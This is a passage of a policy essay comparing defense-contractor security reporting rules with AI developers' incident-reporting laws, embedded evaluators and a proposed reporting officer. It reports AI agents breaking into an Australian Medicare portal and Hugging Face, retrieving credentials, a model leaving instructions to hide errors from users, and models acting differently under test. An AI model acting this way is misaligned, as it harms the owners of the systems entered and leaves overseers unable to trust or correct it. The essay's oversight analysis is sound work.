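The second objection is that a reward gives an employee a reason to wait. Damages depend on how much the government has paid on false claims, so a relator who lets the invoices accumulate could receive a larger reward later. A security officer who did this would leave sensitive data exposed for profit. Under the act, generally only the first person to sue over a given fraud can claim the reward, which helps discourage waiting. At ILC, the consultants or another employee could have sued before Root did. The act also lets a court cut the share of a relator who planned and initiated the violation, which should worry a security director who signed a false score. But a relator who is sure nobody else knows can still gain by waiting, and no published figure shows how long relators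 knew about a fraud before suing.

Companies can avoid some of this by reporting their own violations. Aero Turbine, a California contractor, and the private equity firm Gallant Capital Partners disclosed cybersecurity violations and paid $1.75 million, with credit for cooperating, according to the Department of Justice's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M*. The chance that an employee will sue first gives companies more reason to disclose, so rewards for relators may lead to some reports that a count of relators' cases would miss.

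The most important objection for FSOs is that the act covers only false claims for government money, not dangerous conduct in general. Since *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the requirement the company broke must also be material, meaning important to the government's decision to pay. An FSO whose company concealed the loss of a classified file would have to connect the concealment to an invoice and show that the customer might have refused to pay had it known. The FSO would also have to explain what happened, without revealing anything classified, in a complaint that the court will eventually make public.

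## AI developers' reporting laws and the Medicare portal incident

AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, had few reporting duties until recently. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require them to report certain serious incidents to a government office. In June 2026 an AI agent, a model that can take actions on a computer, broke into an Australian government website while its maker, OpenAI, was training and testing it. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. This is the best-documented case of a developer reporting late, and none of those laws appears to have covered it.

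### What developers must report

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended in March 2026 to align it with California's law, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The EU's AI Act has its own reporting duty, and a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets out how signatories will carry out that duty.

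| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | Theft of or tampering with a model that injures someone; loss of control that injures someone; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to escape controls and so makes a catastrophe more likely | Nearly the same | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment. The code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches |
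| Who owes the report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | The same | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours in the same emergencies | "Without undue delay" in the act; 2 to 15 days in the code, depending on the harm |
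| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Protection for employees | Covers staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | None of its own; the state's general whistleblower law applies | The EU's whistleblower directive |

The American deadlines differ the most. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's 72-hour limit a marked departure from California's 15 days. Both deadlines are more precise than § 117.8 of the NISPOM rule.

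But developers have far fewer events to report than cleared contractors, who must report even a suspected compromise of one classified file. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the incidents that developers must report, most of which require that someone has already suffered harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer, which counts only if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely. California defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

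The reports can be brief. California's code, as published by Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* quotes almost identical wording from New York's act. Unlike a contractor's final report on a lost file, a developer's report does not have to name the people responsible. That may make developers more willing to report, but it makes it harder for the state to notice when the same manager was responsible for several incidents.

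Members of the public can also report incidents in both states. They cannot sue under New York's act, so it offers employees no reward comparable to the one Philip Root received from the ILC settlement.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law. California will start publishing annual summaries of incident reports in 2027 and New York in 2028, so there is no official count yet of the incidents developers have reported or left out.

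None of these laws requires a specific officer to report. The duty falls on the developer, as it does on the contractor under § 117.8, but a contractor must also appoint an FSO and a senior management official. SB 53 requires developers to describe their internal governance and incident response systems, according to Brookings, but lets them decide who does what. The EU code goes further. Its signatories agree to make suitable executives responsible for managing the response to serious incidents, though the code does not require those executives to report over the company's objection.

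### Employees who report their employer

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate that the company has broken the act, or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and update them monthly on the company's response to their concern.

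SB 53 divides the burden of proof in employees' reprisal claims as 10 U.S.C. 4701 did in the STR case, so the developer must meet the same "clear and convincing" standard that STR failed to meet.

SB 53 protects safety staff *because* of their jobs, the opposite of the approach in *Ramseyer* and the other older False Claims Act rulings. The drawback is that an engineer on another team who sees something alarming has to rely on general employment law. So does a safety researcher who warns of model misbehavior that doesn't violate the act and falls well short of a catastrophic risk.

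### How the agent got in

OpenAI had given an experimental model a research question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model was for internal use only and lacked the full safeguards of the company's public products. It was supposed to answer from published statistics.

The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on almost 100 pages of government emails and texts. It then turned to Services Australia's portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. It found that, without an account or password, it could send instructions through the public reporting page and make the server carry them out.

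IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's account of what followed. The model ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened anyone's medical records. OpenAI's agents had also used an exposed access key to query a reporting system at the Victorian health department, though OpenAI was unsure how much of that information should have been accessible.

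### Who knew, and when

The table uses Australian time. The break-in happened between 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19, which was still June 18 in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned of it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | Apparently nobody | The agent entered the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team | Recorded the incident internally |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | Nobody new | OpenAI emailed an inbox for security tips from the public |
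| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia's cybersecurity team | Found the email in a daily check |
| September 15 | More agency executives and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency | Confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline |
| September 17 | Senior advisers to Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services | Began a written briefing |
| September 19 | The offices of the prime minister and other ministers; the AI Safety Institute; the National Cyber Security Coordinator | Held briefings |
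| September 23 | The public | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breaches |

The break-in went unrecorded for up to 54 days. OpenAI then took at least 29 days to send the email, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days later.

The government blamed OpenAI. Albanese was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), and a later government statement called the disclosure "inadequate". The choice of inbox added about a day and a half, but most of the nine days passed after the agency's staff had read the email. They initially rated the incident "low" in impact and focused on checking and fixing the weakness before telling anyone outside the agency.

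Neither side was eager for the public to find out about the breach. On September 18, Services Australia's chief information security officer wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither would publish anything about it without the other's consent. That could have been a sensible precaution while his team was still fixing the portal, but the government, which complains of late disclosure, was also trying to control its timing.

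It is less clear who inside OpenAI knew about the break-in. The documents show that the security team knew by August 12, but not when senior executives found out. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that chief executive Sam Altman met Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles in September, about a week before the government was formally informed. If that is right, they met after the security team had recorded the break-in, but this does not establish that Altman knew about it.

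### Why OpenAI took so long

A lack of monitoring caused the first part of the delay. OpenAI discovered the break-in only because it began searching billions of past training and testing runs after its agents attacked the AI model host Hugging Face in July.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes his explanation for the choice of recipient, which was that staff had thought of the incident as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. He conceded that OpenAI should have gone to ministers directly.

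The September 10 email was inaccurate even after four weeks of fact-finding. It told Services Australia that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on September 28, OpenAI apologized and listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. In the meantime, Gallagher's office had prepared a briefing that repeated the email's claim. An earlier email with the same mistake would have done less harm, because the agency could have started checking its own records in August.

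Another possible reason is that OpenAI wanted to avoid bad publicity. Earlier in the year, a group of its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but the allegation was about executives. Fortune's article appeared on September 7, and the email to Services Australia went out within three days. The press coverage may have sped up the email, although the company could equally have finished its review that week.

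The evidence for concealment in the Medicare case is therefore circumstantial, and there is a good argument that the company was not hiding the incident. It had no legal duty to write, so if it had been determined to hide the break-in, it could have said nothing. It sent the email anyway, though late and to the wrong address, and Kwon agreed at the hearing that Services Australia might never have discovered the break-in without it.

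OpenAI also had no settled procedure. In its statement on the wiki incident, quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, it said the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting models that act against their developers' intentions. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had been trying to devise a standard for its own voluntary reports. A cleared contractor that loses a file does not have to work out whom to tell, because the rule names DCSA. But the contractor can still wait while it investigates, and DCSA's inspectors would be familiar with the excuse "we wanted to understand the facts."

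### Did any law require the report?

Australian law apparently did not require OpenAI to report the Medicare portal incident. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the inquiry that they could choose whether to tell the government. The written briefing for Gallagher described the incident as having no regulatory implications.

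SB 53 was in force, and OpenAI is a California company, but the break-in injured nobody and was far from a catastrophe. The provision that fits best covers models that deceive their developer, but OpenAI's account describes a model that got past another organization's defenses. Even if the agent had also tricked OpenAI's monitors, the state would have had to show that this made a catastrophe materially more likely.

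New York's act was not yet in force. The EU's reporting duty probably did not apply either, since OpenAI had not put the experimental model on the European market and the incident caused none of the serious harms listed in the EU act.

If the incident had qualified in California, the 15-day deadline, counted from August 12, would have expired on August 27, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. New York's 72-hour deadline would have expired on August 15. Both reports would have gone to an American state office. Neither state's incident-reporting duty requires a developer to inform the organization its model broke into, so OpenAI could have met either deadline without telling Services Australia.

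### Changes since October

At the hearing, Kwon said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in ways they should not. He credited this monitoring for a much faster report the week before, when OpenAI told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. The company had also decided to notify affected organizations even when it did not fully understand what had happened. These are OpenAI's claims, and one quick report a week before a parliamentary hearing is weak evidence of a lasting change.

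By early October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and was spending over $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data from old training runs. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had checked hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar cases involving Australian government websites and found none.

On November 10, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review of the incident and promised a new AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties. He told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting by AI companies. But the third recommendation is only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reports of incidents, including "misaligned behaviour", according to the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes'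 *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no duty and set no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 and has not published the review's findings.

Unlike the American laws, a duty to report "misaligned behaviour" would cover the Medicare break-in, but it could also cover a lot of trivial misbehavior. A developer that searches billions of runs could send a regulator even more weak reports than DCSA gets about suspicious contacts, so the definition of reportable behavior will matter as much as the deadline.

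Two of the other recommendations could work against each other. One is that the government explore legal protections for developers and others who promptly disclose incidents or near misses, modeled on existing limits on how Australian agencies may use what companies tell them about cyberattacks. The other is that officials consider a criminal offense for a company whose model does harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. A developer's report could be the best evidence for such a prosecution. Unless the protections cover that use, a company's lawyers would have good reason to advise it to investigate longer before reporting.

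OpenAI is not expected to face a penalty over the portal. The federal police told the inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### The quicker disclosure at Hugging Face

OpenAI reacted much faster in July, after its agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) gives the dates when the attack happened and when OpenAI discovered it.

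| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | June 18 (June 19 in Australia) | July 11 to 13 |
| The target detected it | September 11, from OpenAI's email | By July 16, on its own |
| OpenAI detected it | By August 12 | July 20 |
| First public disclosure | September 23, by Albanese | July 16, by Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's public account | By September 28 | July 21 |

Hugging Face's first announcement did not identify OpenAI as the source, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue later said the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated, DW reported. OpenAI publicly confirmed the suspicion one day after finding that its agents were probably responsible.

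The reporting delay was a day in the Hugging Face case and more than six weeks in the Services Australia case. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence, whereas Services Australia did not know that anything had happened. For contractors, data spills and lost pages also differ in whether someone else already knows about them. But the attack on Hugging Face was also larger and more urgent, and that alone might explain the faster report.

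### Facility security officers at AI developers

Some AI developers also supply models for classified government work. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies that work in classified environments. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would deploy its models on the Defense Department's classified networks, with cleared OpenAI employees involved.

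Work of this kind does not prove that a developer has an FSO. If a cloud company with its own facility clearance runs the model, and the developer's staff never see anything classified, the developer may not need a clearance. Cleared employees are better evidence, because people in industry normally hold clearances through a cleared company. If OpenAI's engineers hold their clearances through OpenAI, the company must have a facility clearance and therefore an FSO. This conclusion is inferred from the NISPOM rule rather than from a record of an appointment, because the rule does not require companies to publish the name of their FSO.

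If an FSO at OpenAI had learned of the Medicare break-in on August 12, section 117.8 would not have required the FSO to report it. The portal held no classified American information, and the agent was running in OpenAI's own training and testing, not on a system approved for classified work. The duty to report adverse information covers cleared employees, and a model is neither an employee nor cleared.

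The FSO's duties would apply if people or secrets were involved. If a foreign intelligence service tried to recruit a cleared engineer to steal a model, the company would owe DCSA a suspicious contact report, even though the model was unclassified. If a cleared manager lied to investigators about the Medicare incident, the lie could be adverse information. The report would concern the manager's honesty and might contain little about what the model had done.

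A model that misbehaves on a classified network is the hardest case. If an agent there copied a Secret file to an unclassified system, the company would have to handle it like any other data spill. The rule is concerned with where the file went, whether an agent or an engineer moved it. If the agent ignored its instructions but exposed nothing and harmed no system, § 117.8 would probably not require a report, although the behavior might worry the people who trained it just as much.

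## A reporting officer inside an AI developer

The laws that require AI developers to report incidents largely let each company decide which employee handles the reports. The proposals for roles most like an FSO's would mostly send outsiders into the company to look for problems. Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let some outsiders in.

### Who has proposed what

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of AI models by qualified third parties. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. He also wanted a government agency to be able to block or withdraw unacceptably risky models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can with aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

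In September he pledged to bring "embedded evaluators" into Anthropic, meaning researchers from other organizations who work inside a developer and study its models, records and practices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised such evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for this. Outsiders used to test a model shortly before its release, but the worst losses of control may happen earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, which a test of the finished model cannot reveal. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion. The Medicare break-in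 still supports the argument, because the model involved was for internal use only.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is broader but voluntary. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord also covers internal controls and a board committee, which would resemble the security committee at a foreign-owned contractor, except that the government would presumably have no veto over its members.

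UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. But those inspectors answer to a regulator, while Anthropic chose its evaluators and could presumably ask them to leave. Giving a resident inspector a legal right to stay would require a statute.

Draft international agreements on AI also rely on staff to report breaches. From outside the data center, a forbidden training run may look much like permitted work, so the people running it could be the first to know of a breach.

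### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three access tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

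On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The table compares the Apollo team's terms with METR's at Anthropic, using details from CNA, UA.News and Apollo.

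| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and records | Broadly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can use | Material relevant to agreed claims, models and periods |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Only staff whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest others |
| What the company can keep out of a report | Customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
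| Explaining what is missing | METR can describe the type of material removed and say whether it agrees | Apollo can explain how the gaps affect its conclusions |

The terms on talking to staff matter most for reporting. According to NPR, if an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with the employee. If that employee wanted to report a manager, the company would therefore probably find out. By contrast, DCSA can interview a contractor's employees in private, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.7 Procedures* also lets it arrive unannounced.

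Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a manager ordered a monitoring system switched off. If the logs do not show this and OpenAI will not confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but not what the engineer said.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. He is right about Apollo, since few employees need permission to talk to most of their colleagues. NPR also quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, as saying that none of the four organizations could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that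 it expects to deepen the relationships.

The other three agreements differ. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behavior, and will set its own priorities within agreed limits. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce has access only to the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

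Anthropic's terms also came out of negotiation. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on October 5. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Ten days later, it gave METR the right to publish without prior approval. A company that grants such a right voluntarily can presumably decline to renew it, whereas a contractor must accept security reviews to keep its clearance.

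Evaluators and FSOs also have different jobs. The announced terms provide for studies and published reports. METR has the right to publish an assessment of an incident at Anthropic, but the terms do not appear to require an evaluator who discovers a break-in to tell a government or the victim within days.

### Section 117.8 rewritten

The table below adapts the main reports in § 117.8 to an AI developer. The counterparts, triggers and recipients are inferences from the existing rule and the cases, and do not come from any law or published proposal. "Regulator" means a national AI regulator, which the United States would have to create or designate. "Weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it.

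| Report in § 117.8 | AI counterpart | Trigger | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage or sabotage | Theft of weights, or secret tampering with a model | Any sign of an actual or possible attempt | FBI, with a copy to the regulator |
| Suspicious contact | An outsider seeking weights, training code or a way around safeguards | An approach to anyone who has access to them | Regulator |
| Adverse information | An employee who disables monitoring or falsifies a test | A record of the act, or a witness the company can name | Regulator |
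| Loss or compromise | An agent acting outside its authorization | Signs that it entered a system or used a password without permission, or hid its actions | Regulator and the owner of any system it entered |
| Changed conditions at the company | An undeclared training run | A large run that starts without a declaration or exceeds the declared size | Regulator, and the international body under any agreement |
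| Inability to safeguard material | A failure of monitoring or containment | A model above a set capability level keeps running without the safeguard | Regulator |
| Problems at a prime contractor or subcontractor | Problems at a developer or its cloud provider | Computing use that does not match the declaration, or poor protection of weights | Regulator |
| None | A dangerous-capability result | The first test score above a threshold set in advance | Regulator, in confidence |

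The first row needs the least change. Weights are files, so investigators can ask where copies went and who had access, much as they would with a classified document. The present rule's provision on forensic access is worth keeping. According to the eCFR, after a cyber incident a contractor must give Defense Department staff access to the equipment and information they need for their own forensic analysis, but only to determine whether the department's information was taken. An AI regulator with a similar power could examine the logs itself instead of relying on the developer's account.

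A duty to report undeclared runs requires an earlier duty to declare large ones. A contractor normally reports a new owner or address because the change matters to DCSA, but a training run is ordinary business until someone sets a limit. The cloud provider can be a second source of reports because it knows how much computing power the developer is using. Unlike a subcontractor under § 117.8, the provider should not have to tell the developer about its report, because a warning would give the developer time to rename the run or split it in two.

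For agents, it is hard to set the reporting trigger at the right level. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that during training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol left instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behavior from users. The model harmed nobody and, as described, entered no outside system. The incident would still be reportable under the table's criteria because the model tried to conceal something. It would not be reportable if a model opened the wrong folder on a test computer and said so.

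The number of reports at this level might be manageable. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A regulator could read 80 reports carefully. But those incidents are only alleged, and a developer that had to search all its training records for concealment might find thousands of cases.

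The first report should be due within 72 hours of the first credible sign, as in New York's law, with a fuller report when the investigation ends. Section 117.8 allows a contractor to wait for a preliminary inquiry, but the Medicare case showed that this could take an AI developer weeks. A short, early report will sometimes be wrong, but the regulator could accept that if the company corrected it promptly.

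The adverse information report is the one that transfers least well to an AI developer. DCSA can use it to decide whether a person should keep a clearance, but most AI researchers have no clearance for a regulator to reconsider. A hostile manager could use a broad duty to report doubts about researchers' character against them, and the reports would give the regulator little to act on. The table therefore limits this report to acts against safeguards. The rule should also state that talking to a regulator or an approved evaluator is never adverse information.

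### What does not transfer

Classified documents carry markings, and the FSO at the radar company could look up whether a detection range was Secret. Suppose an AI developer treats a score of 60 on a biology test as a sign of danger. Its model scores 61, then 57 after the team rewords the questions. The team may honestly believe the second result is more accurate, and may also want to release the model on Friday.

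The officer cannot determine from any guide which score is right. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" beyond the tested setting. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less reliable as testers move from single models to groups of agents. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

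The best partial solution is to make the first score over the threshold reportable and let the developer attach the second score and its objections. Specialists at the regulator would then interpret the scores. This would produce false alarms. It would also tempt the developer to set the threshold high or avoid a test it expected the model to fail, so the regulator would need some say in the threshold and the choice of tests.

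The officer would also need technical help. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a contractor that runs classified computer systems on its premises must appoint an information system security manager whose competence matches the complexity of those systems. An AI developer could divide the work the same way, with one person responsible for reporting and another able to judge a training log.

The government also has less power over an AI developer than over a contractor, because the developer owns its models and doesn't need a clearance, which an agency could withdraw, to sell them to the public. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than OpenAI was spending every two days to review its old training runs.

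Amodei's proposed agency, which could block a model's release, comes closest to supplying the missing sanction. But a developer could still use the blocked model internally, where Apollo expects some of the most severe risks to arise. To have as much effect as the loss of a clearance, the sanction would also have to cover internal use and further training. A regulator might hesitate to impose such a heavy penalty for a late report, just as DCSA might hesitate to end a useful contractor's business. Smaller sanctions, such as a temporary limit on the affected model, would be easier to use.

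The small number of companies is an advantage. If DCSA's 329 field staff were divided evenly among the six companies in the White House accord, each company would have about 55 inspectors. Government salaries would make it hard to hire people who understand AI training, but even ten inspectors per company would provide much closer oversight than a visit every two or three years.

More people would help, judging by the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site at OpenAI and had so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs makes a similar point about METR's new team in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access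 to assess AI risks*. He says that six people cannot audit a leading developer, and that large banks get whole teams of rotating examiners. Suzu Labs is itself a security firm, and nobody has measured how much a team of six misses.

### An employee or an outsider

An employee would see more than Apollo's team, because researchers talk over lunch, complain in private messages and notice when a colleague stops running a test. A permanent employee also knows which engineer to ask about an odd result, while Apollo's team will spend part of its four months learning whom to ask.

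In principle, an outsider depends less on the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators should neither hold equity in the company they evaluate nor depend on it financially or operationally. In practice, many assessors are small and at risk of becoming dependent on the companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*.

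Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting company with which it already ran a joint business group, as its first embedded evaluator and said it would pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Goodfire may be less dependent on OpenAI than it appears. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused.

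Under either arrangement, the officer might come to side with the company. An employee with stock options could lose a lot of money if a bad report came out before a public share offering. Fixed pay without equity would remove that motive, but the officer could still be swayed by friendships or by a shared belief that the company is more careful than its rivals. Rotating officers would reduce those influences, but it would also remove people just as they had learned where to look for problems.

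OpenAI's rules for assessors include "cool off periods", and the developers have discussed barring evaluators from working at two companies at once, according to Reuters. The bar is meant to protect trade secrets, but it could also make an evaluator depend on a single developer for work. Public funding, or a levy that the regulator collects and distributes, would be a better way to pay evaluators.

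Another objection is that staff would hide problems from anyone they knew had to report them. They could move conversations to personal phones, and describe awkward results vaguely or not write them down. The company could end up knowing less than before. Staff would have even more reason to hide problems if reports named the people responsible, as a contractor's final report must.

Before OpenAI announced its agreements with the four organizations, it fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried the company would search their phones.

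If he is right, the staff were hiding things from their employer rather than from the evaluators, and a protected officer might make them more willing to talk. If OpenAI is right, the case offers little evidence about either fear. No published study compares what employees disclosed before and after evaluators arrived.

A sensible rule would leave names out of the first report and would not punish employees for honest mistakes they report promptly, but it would still penalize concealment. This would give most people less reason to keep quiet, though a researcher might still do so if they fear the delay of a favorite project more than any punishment.

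Having both an employee and outsiders is probably better. The employee would handle daily reports, and outside evaluators or inspectors would check samples of the records and privately interview staff they chose themselves. Foreign-owned contractors already pair an FSO with government-approved directors for much the same reason.

### Protection from dismissal

The two-year wait for a recommendation in the STR case is the best argument for requiring a developer to get the regulator's consent before dismissing its officer. The regulator would then decide before any harm was done. The requirement would also show other employees that the developer could not dismiss the officer the week after an awkward report.

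The best argument against consent is that it could leave a company with an officer who is incompetent, abusive or careless with secrets. In a case like the OpenAI dismissals, a regulator might need weeks to decide who was right, and the company could not reasonably leave a suspected leaker with access to its weights in the meantime.

A compromise would let the developer suspend the officer's access immediately, while the officer stayed on full pay and a deputy took over the reports. The regulator would have 30 days to approve or refuse the dismissal. It would also have to approve cuts to the officer's pay or staff, because a manager who cannot dismiss an officer can still take away the resources the officer needs. The risk is that an understaffed regulator would approve every request.

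### A duty on the person or the company

The case for placing the reporting duty on the company is that it has the money, the logs and the power to stop a model. If one employee were personally liable, executives could blame that employee for a failure they had caused by refusing to pay for monitoring. Good candidates might also turn the job down, and whoever took it might report every trivial error to protect themselves.

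The case for a personal duty is that it would help an officer whom management has overruled, like the FSO who disagrees with a senior management official over a compromised file. The officer could say that they would be breaking the law by not reporting, which an executive would find hard to argue with.

Both the company and the officer could have a duty to report. The company would be responsible for every report, and the officer would have to file independently if management refused or missed the deadline. The officer would be liable only for knowingly staying silent, so an honest misjudgment of a test score would carry no penalty. Each year the chief executive would certify that the company had inspected its own program, as a contractor's senior management official does. The certification would also state that nobody had blocked a report. A reward like Philip Root's would be a poor fit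 for this officer, because someone who could earn millions from a violation might let it continue.

### Reports to a national or an international body

A national regulator is the natural recipient for most incident reports. It can send inspectors, compel the company to hand over records and protect the officer under national employment law. It can also keep a test result showing a dangerous capability secret, whereas rival governments could learn from a report to an international body what has become possible and roughly how much computing power it took.

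Reporting to a national regulator doesn't work if the government itself is breaking an agreement. Suppose several countries agree to limit the size of training runs, and one of them secretly asks a developer to exceed the limit. An officer who reports the run to the regulator is telling the same government that asked for it. If the regulator does nothing, the other countries never find out. DCSA has no such conflict when a contractor loses a Secret file, because the American government wants its own secrets kept.

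An officer who reports to an international body instead may be committing a crime at home, particularly if the government has classified the run. The agreement would therefore have to require each country to pass a law permitting such reports, but a government willing to cheat on the limit might also ignore that law. The officer might need somewhere safe to live abroad, which no employment statute can provide.

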